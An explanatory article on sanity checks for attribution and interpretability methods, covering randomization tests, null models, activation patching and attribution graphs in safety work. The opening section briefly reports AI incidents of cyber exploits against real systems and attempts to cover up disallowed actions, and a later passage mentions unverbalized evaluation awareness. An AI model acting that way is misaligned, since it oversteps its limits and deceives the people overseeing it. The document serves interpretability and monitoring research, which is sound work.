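# Sanity checks and axiom tests for attribution methods in AI safety

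## Attribution outputs and the ways they can mislead

An attribution method scores parts of a machine-learning model or its input by estimating how much each contributed to a single output. When a network labels a photograph, the method might score every pixel. When a language model predicts the next word of a sentence, it might score the words so far or the internal parts of the model. Researchers use the scores to debug models, to study how models work and, increasingly, as evidence about whether a model is safe.

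Attribution scores can look right without depending on anything the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied guided backpropagation, a common method for scoring pixels, to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For a picture of a junco, a small songbird, the method produced a heatmap with the bird clearly visible in it. They then replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. The heatmap stayed practically the same. An edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data, produces a strikingly similar picture. Someone who saw only the first heatmap would probably conclude that the network recognized the junco by its shape, but an untrained network would have given practically the same heatmap.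 Such a pattern is an artifact, meaning that it comes from the method, the arithmetic or the architecture rather than from what the model learned.

Developers of large language models now want evidence about model internals for everyday safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from a long-term attempt to understand networks completely. As of December 2026, the team concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model does not verbalize and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch less than it used to, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down. Another is that investigators had to work out what drove the model's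 decisions after a run of incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar turn towards directly useful work a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Scoring the input

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) treats attribution as the single problem of finding a function that takes a model's output and returns a score for each item on a list. The items may be input features, such as pixels or tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), or internal components, such as neurons and layers. They may also be training examples, and this branch, called data attribution, has its own literature. Much recent work also scores features that researchers extract from a model's internal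 activity with a second network.

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. It gives each pixel xᵢ in an input x the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score S would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value. The two methods can rank features differently even on a trivial model. For S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the point (1, 10), the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient times input gives 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are valid because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product measures how much each feature contributes to the total compared with an input of zero. Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

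Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. On the backward pass through each unit, guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero, so that only positive influences remain. GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse maps of the picture. It averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part.

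Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, under a conservation rule that the total should stay the same from layer to layer. Epsilon-LRP, a common variant, gives exactly the same result as gradient times input on ReLU networks without additive bias terms, an equivalence that Adebayo and colleagues take from earlier work.

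In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that every one assumes, explicitly or implicitly, what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or what quantity to pass backwards. They also warn against reading the scores causally, since most describe associations relative to a chosen reference, not the effect of changing something in the world.

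### Scoring components and learned features

Researchers can intervene directly on a model's internal components. In ablation, they remove a component's activation (the numbers it outputs), typically by setting it to zero or to its average, and measure how the model's answer changes. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one layer, with the value saved from the first run. They compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", then repeat this for every layer. If a patch pushes the answer towards "Paris", the patched layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Components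 that deal only with English grammar will not show up, because the two prompts have the same grammar. Researchers use these results to assemble a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

The sweep takes a lot of compute because each patch needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. The formula closely resembles gradient times input, with the difference between two runs in place of the raw input.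 Like any straight-line approximation, it can be inaccurate where the function curves.

Neurons may be the wrong parts to score, because in many models a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), a long list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds the activation as W₂z + b₂. Training penalizes both the rebuilding error and the number of features in use. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. An SAE only supplies the features, so another method has to score them.

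Attribution graphs do both jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to imitate what a block of neurons computes. Replacing the original blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model made of more readable features. The graph for one prompt has a node for each active feature, input token and candidate output, plus error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight, and the values of a feature's incoming edges sum to its input. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%.

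The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer test network picked the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms for a specific prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but the researchers caution that the two models may still reach that output by different mechanisms. They therefore perturbed features in the original model and found that the effects generally followed the attribution graph, with some deviations.

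### Plausibility and faithfulness

People can easily read a story into any of these outputs, but a convincing story is weak evidence of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The junco heatmap was plausible but not faithful. As an example of the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

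Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no bearing on the model's decisions.

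The problem has already come up in safety audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training pairs of language models to turn an activation into a written description and the description back into the activation. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases of unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which the model represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong. The team therefore corroborated its audit findings with independent methods, which seems appropriate for any fluent explanation.

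### False positives and false negatives

An unfaithful attribution can report a mechanism that is absent. In a safety investigation, this false positive sends people looking for a cause that does not exist. An unfaithful attribution can also miss a mechanism that is present, and this false negative can lead investigators to treat a dangerous process as harmless.

The standard way to expose false positives is to analyse a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose signal appeared to predict the emotions on display. The usual analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper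 collects similar reports from AI, where attribution methods, SAEs and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy false positives, but not effects that are large compared with chance and still typical of a randomized network.

False negatives are harder to notice because nothing in the output looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues found two sources of them in attribution patching. First, a component may feed into a flat part of a function, as when an attention weight is already close to its maximum. The local gradient there is almost zero, even though the full change from patching would have a large effect. Second, a component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, with effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one of them can make the total look negligible. Their usual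 safeguard, running real activation patching on the highest-scoring components, filters out false positives but misses components that scored near zero, so they add a separate test that patches random groups of the remaining components.

Real patching can also miss important components, and which ones it misses depends on its direction. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting either one alone in a normal run changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the answer needs both components, restoring either one alone in a corrupted run changes nothing, so again both look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such structures occur in real language models. Some have backup attention heads, which take over a head's function when researchers disable it. The backup usually compensates only partially. In one study it made up about 70% of the lost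 effect, so the original head still showed some effect but looked much less important than it was.

Attribution graphs treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as fixed and do not explain it, so they may understate the influence of words that act through it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention.

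Null models don't help with any of this. A method that returned an empty output for every network would pass a null-model test because it would never report a mechanism in a random network, but it would also miss every mechanism in a trained one.

### What a passed check establishes

Replacing the weights of the junco network tested a method, and showed that guided backpropagation is a poor guide to what such networks have learned, whatever the input image. Patching a component that scored highly on one prompt tests the explanation of a single output. Success there doesn't justify general trust in the method used to find the component, and even for that component the result covers only the kind of prompts in the experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for evaluation of both methods and individual outputs when they ask researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. A method might be faithful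 enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable in one region of the input space but not elsewhere. For a safety claim about one incident, evidence about the particular output matters more than the method's average record.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight-randomization check as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Failing it therefore counts heavily against a method for any task that depends on what the model learned, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the method's favor. For example, a program that printed random noise seeded by the model's weights would pass, even though the noise explains nothing, because its output would change completely whenever the weights did.

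*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found the condition weak in practice as well. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on tasks redesigned to remove confounding factors, so the check gave no reason to prefer either. A sufficient check would have to compare each map with the correct one, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained network.

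## Randomizing the model's weights or labels

The junco experiment was one run of a test that applies to any attribution method. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as a function S that turns an input x into a score for each class, and an attribution method as a function E that turns the same input into a map of the same shape. They keep the image and the method fixed, remove what the model has learned, and compare the new map with the old one. If the two maps are alike, the method's output does not depend on what the model learned, so the method is unsuitable for tasks that do, such as debugging.

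The model parameter randomization test (later shortened to MPRT) replaces the model's weights with random numbers. The data randomization test trains the model with the same procedure but on shuffled labels, so the model learns something useless.

### The procedure

Cascading randomization, the procedure used in the junco experiment, randomizes a network step by step from the output end, or top, down to the input, and produces a new map after each step. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. In each block, they replaced the filter weights, the biases and the variables that rescale activations between layers with values drawn from a truncated normal distribution. They found the same results with a uniform distribution.

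Independent randomization resets a single layer to random weights and leaves the rest as trained. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers a map depends on. Cascading randomization cannot show this, because each step also includes the layers randomized in earlier steps.

The label test requires training a second network. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), then trained the same architectures on the shuffled data to more than 95% training accuracy. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures, a network can only reach that figure by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then computed maps for the same test images with both the properly trained network and the memorizing one. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned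 diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after such a shuffle does not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

To compare maps, they used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs, which ranks all pixels by score in each map and correlates the ranks.
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class.
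- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their means, variances and covariance.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of edges in each part of a map.

They computed SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both measures suit natural photographs. To see what a low value looks like, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. For the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

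### Results by method

The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the randomization went on, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, did not. This held for every architecture and dataset in the cascade. The maps from the two guided methods also stayed almost the same whichever single layer the researchers reset. The researchers then tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the maps from the trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

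The similarity measures gave conflicting results for integrated gradients and gradient times input. The outline of the junco was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and SSIM, HOG and the absolute rank correlation all reflected this resemblance to the original map. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Roughly the same pixels still had large scores, though the signs of those scores had become arbitrary.

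GradCAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores are among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, the two methods that fail. GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high whatever the network has learned.

Shuffling the labels gave similar results, except that guided backpropagation's map changed visibly this time, though it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The gradient changed substantially, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the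 network had only memorized random labels.

### Why outlines survive

Gradient times input keeps the image's outline even when the weights are random, because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients, and the structure of the image dominated the products. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, since a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is. The same effect appears in a linear model f(x) = w·x, where the gradient is w, so random weights give a gradient map of white noise. Integrated gradients with a black baseline instead multiplies each weight by its pixel value, which gives a noisy copy of the image.

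A convolutional architecture can also produce outlines without training. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a small network that slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine of these ReLUs, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge some are active and others are not, which changes the gradient, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random.

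This explains the resemblance to an edge detector. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like the edge detector's, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. Blanking out everything in a picture except its edges left the maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM much the same. People are also inclined to accept such maps because they expect a classifier to use the edges of the main object.

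Guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. For each patch of the image, the gradient is the sum of the filters active there, each multiplied by its output weight. Each active filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so on average the active filters point in the patch's direction. In the plain gradient, the output weights are randomly positive or negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, which prevents the cancellation, so the sum resembles the patch. Combining the patches approximately reproduces the image, whichever class is chosen.

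The recovery needs only on the order of a thousand filters for 3×3 filters on a colour image and a permitted error of 0.1. The number required grows with the size of a filter and with the inverse square of the error. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deeper random networks. They also show that DeconvNet, an older method that drops negative gradients in a similar way, yields noise in the simple network. Once the network has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, DeconvNet behaves like guided backpropagation.

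The proof does not carry over directly to trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random numbers, so the evidence there is experimental. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a trained VGG-16, another image classifier, and computed maps for the top class and several classes chosen at random. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same clean picture every time, as expected from a method that partly recovers its input.

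### Noise passes the test

These results give good reasons to distrust guided backpropagation. They give much weaker reasons to trust the methods that passed, because a map can also change under randomization by being noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that noise gets the best possible score. For matching patches from two maps, they write the SSIM as

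SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c and d positive constants. The theorem fixes the means and variances and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The covariance appears only in the numerator of the second fraction, so the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. The first fraction can never exceed 1 in size, because 2μ₁μ₂ is never larger than μ₁² + μ₂². The minimum is therefore at most d/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d). If both variances are 0.05 and d is 0.0009, for example, that comes to about 0.009.

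If a method gave every pixel an independent random number, any two of its maps would have zero covariance, and it would reach this minimum without using the model. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. Adebayo and colleagues' calibration had already suggested this by showing that noise scores about zero, so a high similarity is meaningful but a low one may not be.

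The problem affects real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate so much from pixel to pixel that they statistically resemble noise. Gradient times input has the same noise, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have somewhat less. When the plain gradient changes completely under randomization, part of the change may come from its dependence on the weights and part from this noise, and the similarity score cannot separate them. In the published version, Binder and colleagues (2023) also warn that someone who tunes an attribution method's settings to do well on the test may select for noise.

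### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure during the cascade. Suppose the lower layers, φ, still have their trained weights and the upper layers, g, are random, so the network computes g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to some pixel, nothing built on top of φ can respond to it either, so a faithful method should give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization.

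One experiment on VGG-16 kept the weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. Both before and after randomization, the maps marked lake surfaces, grass and skin as irrelevant and highlighted the outline of a fish, a golf ball and the features of a face. Maps of the activity at layer 12 showed a similar pattern, which means much of the structure came from below the randomized layers.

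Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues compare a group of large activations with an equally sized group of small ones, both feeding into a neuron with random weights. If every large activation is at least ten times every small one, the small group will match or outweigh a positive contribution from the large group at most about 3% of the time. The output may change a lot, but the same regions of the image continue to dominate it.

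Skip connections preserve even more. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to a copy of its input, and that copy passes through no weights that could be randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed. They used LRP to separate the two routes through the block. The part of the explanation that ran through the random weights changed strongly, while the larger part that ran through the skip connection stayed practically the same. The similar maps were right in this case, because the network was still doing much the same thing.

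This objection applies to the intermediate steps of the cascade and to single-layer randomization. It is weaker against the final step, where no trained weights remain in the lower layers to pass structure upward. It does not defend guided backpropagation there, because the junco map survived that step too and Nie and colleagues' proof concerns fully random networks.

### Occlusion tests rank the methods differently

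Binder and colleagues began their study because another common test, occlusion, contradicted this one. In occlusion, researchers cover the parts of the image with the highest attribution scores and measure how far the model's confidence falls. It should fall steeply, because a good map's highest scores should mark the parts that matter most. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, whereas the order was reversed under weight randomization.

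Gradient noise and the structure that survives in the lower layers explain much of the conflict between randomization tests and tests of how well a map locates important regions. Noisy maps do well on the first and badly on the second, while smooth, stable maps do the reverse.

Still, success at occlusion does not prove that guided backpropagation reveals what the model learned. Blurring removes edges, and most image classifiers lose confidence when the main object's edges disappear, so a plain edge detector might also do well on this test. The comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues acknowledge other limits: half-blurred pictures are unlike anything in the training data, and a different way of covering regions would give different numbers. In their view, occlusion at least tests the trained model people care about, while randomization replaces it with an implausible one.

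### Signs

The earliest dispute over the test was about the signs of attribution values. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a shorter paper preceding *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. They suspected that the explanations are dominated by low-level features, which the architecture largely determines.

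Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*, replied that two choices in the analysis had produced the result. The analysis ignored the signs of the scores and, for integrated gradients, included pixels that scored zero only because they matched the baseline. A black pixel with a black baseline scores zero in every network, so such pixels make any two maps look more alike. When Sundararajan and Taly restored the signs and left out these pixels, the integrated gradients of a random network and a trained one were uncorrelated.

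*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* superseded the shorter paper and reports the rank correlation for both signed and absolute values, which is why integrated gradients has a mixed result there. By then there was little disagreement about the numbers, and what remained depended on how people use the map. The signed scores that someone might feed into a further calculation do depend on the weights, but someone looking at a heatmap of bright pixels sees an outline that mostly comes from the image. Sundararajan and Taly write that more work is needed on how viewers interpret the difference.

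### The choice of task

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the test because of a property of the data. A typical MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network still carries a good deal of information about its input, so its map could reasonably highlight the digit too. The maps would then agree even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, because they often show one centred object that corresponds to the label.

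They express this with causal graphs. They want to measure how the choice of model, trained or random, affects the map. But the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use, and the images also affect the map. This makes the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison. The standard remedy is to compute the difference between the maps for each task and average over the tasks that the image could have come from. On this view, Adebayo and colleagues ran the special case in which only natural tasks count.

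Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of MNIST digits at random and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object decided the label.
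- They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from one fixed group of classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps covered only the espresso, while those of a random network, and of one without the extra training, covered both pictures.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both did well on these tasks. So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network learned, at least when the network must ignore part of the picture. This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues' theorem, which is about random networks.

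The causal version of the test is very easy to pass, though. A method passes if its maps for trained and random networks differ on even one of the tasks being averaged, no matter how many other tasks show no difference. But an investigator usually has one model and one task. If trained and random networks give the same map on that task, the map is uninformative, however well the method does on other tasks.

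### Text and other models

Results from image classifiers do not necessarily hold for language models. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascade on an Inception network and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They tested integrated gradients with and without its usual final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline.

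For images, the outline survived randomization only with the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade on, and SSIM was roughly half as high. For text, both versions changed immediately, and the median similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to how language models represent words. Each token is a long list of numbers without visible structure, and researchers add up the scores over the list to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, which also removes whatever pattern the input contributed.

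Part of the contrast may come from the measures instead. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text. When they applied the Spearman correlation to the image maps, it also fell to about zero after the first layer, with or without the multiplication. Their clearest result is the effect of the multiplication on images, and their advice to compare maps with and without it is easy to follow.

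The outcome can also vary between models doing the same job. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to several detectors, and the method failed the weight test on one of them, Faster R-CNN. A pass on one architecture is therefore weak evidence of a pass on another, so anyone relying on the test should run it on the model under investigation.

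### Smooth and Efficient MPRT

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. They first compared the usual order of randomization, which starts at the output layer, with starting at the input layer, which destroys the low-level features that otherwise pass up through the network. In either order, randomizing a single layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance, about 0.1%. But every method's attributions changed more when randomization started at the input, and the gaps between methods shrank. Guided backpropagation and a variant of LRP, whose attributions had seemed almost unaffected by the weights in the usual order, were now sensitive to them. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

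Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by adding small random disturbances to copies of the image and averaging their maps before comparing the trained and randomized models. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies, since the results changed little beyond that. If noise had made the gradient methods look better by lowering their similarity scores, averaging should raise those scores. It did, while the scores for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the original differences between methods, but on these figures most of the gap remains.

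Efficient MPRT does without similarity altogether. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The final result is

(H′ − H)/H

where H is the entropy for the trained model and H′ the entropy for the fully randomized one. A positive value means that the map became more disordered when the model did. Only two maps are necessary, and the order of randomization no longer matters.

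This version assumes that a faithful map of a random network must be more disordered than a map of a trained one, which is plausible but is not the same as depending on the weights. It ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, contrary to the original result. Hedström and colleagues included a control that assigned scores at random. The control scored lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still scored slightly higher than GradCAM, SmoothGrad or epsilon-LRP, which makes the test a poor basis for ranking methods.

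To check whether the repairs made the test more reliable, they disturbed the inputs and the models, sometimes slightly and sometimes drastically. A reliable test's results should stay stable after slight disturbances and change after drastic ones. They combined these two properties into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal, and calculated it for 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods. The repairs raised the average score only slightly, from about 0.61 for the original test to 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.65 for Efficient MPRT. Each repair scored below the original in four of the 16 cases, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

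### What a pass or a fail supports

Researchers still use the original procedure to vouch for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and randomizes its weights cumulatively from the top layer down. The rank correlation with the original maps was low, although the Pearson correlation was higher. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map can do that and still highlight the wrong regions. Studies of language models similarly use randomly initialized models as baselines for features and probes.

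Developers can also design a method to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP so that most of the bird's outline disappears during cascading randomization, and a digit's shape disappears when the network has been trained on randomized data. This may be an improvement where the outline came only from the input. But if Binder and colleagues are right that a faithful map should retain some structure while the lower layers are intact, making the map change as fast as possible is not a sensible goal.

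Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as pass-or-fail, and not using the similarity score to choose between methods. That advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how much change counts as a pass. The maps changed at least a little for every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, so all of them pass by the loosest standard. Hedström and colleagues set no cutoff, and neither did Adebayo and colleagues. Anyone who wants to use the test as a requirement would have to choose the measure and the threshold before seeing the maps.

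A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that the comparison was fair. The randomized model's output must have changed, which skip connections can prevent. The comparison should keep the signs of the attributions if people will use them. The task should also be one where a correct map for the trained model would look different from a map for an untrained one. If the map stays the same under these conditions, an investigator cannot use it as evidence of what the model learned. However, the failure does not show that the highlighted features are irrelevant. The network that recognized the junco may well have relied on the bird's outline, but the guided backpropagation map would have shown that outline either way.

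An attribution method that passes a randomization test is worth testing further, because it doesn't ignore the model as an edge detector would. Its scores could still be incorrect or mostly noise, and another method could do better. To find out, researchers need other evidence, such as how the output changes when they remove the components that the attribution map highlights.

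## Random baselines for features and probes in language models

Randomization tests on image classifiers compare two heatmaps. Analyses of language models often produce a single number instead, such as a classifier's accuracy or a score for how well a short description fits a feature. Researchers can run the same analysis on a random network and see how close it comes to the same number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The random networks are the equivalent of the dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions in a brain scan.

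In a demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights. They averaged each layer's activations over the sentence, split the averages into principal components (the directions in which they vary most), and correlated each component with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05, which means chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after correction.

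They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, and it did better than guessing on held-out sentences. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so their average keeps some information about which words the sentence contains, and a word like "awful" is a good predictor of the label.

The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

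- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the analysis omits a correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations and conclude that the network computes it.

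The BERT demonstration involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Standard statistical methods can deal with estimation error, and comparison with a random network exposes many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest of the four problems.

### The null test

Researchers first choose a statistic T that measures how good the explanation is. For a probe, this could be its accuracy. For an attribution method, it could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. They calculate T for the trained model, then build B null models and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the training of any probe. The p-value is

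p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of random networks, B. The smallest possible p is then 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100, so 20 are enough for a single test at the usual 5% threshold.

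They are not enough for a search through many layers. BERT-base has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 null models. The paper's claim that no dead salmon can remain when the null models have fully random weights is also slightly too strong, because up to one random network in twenty would still pass at a 5% threshold.

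The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, using 100 null models for each. For sentiment, they trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a rising trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers outperformed the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with guessing.

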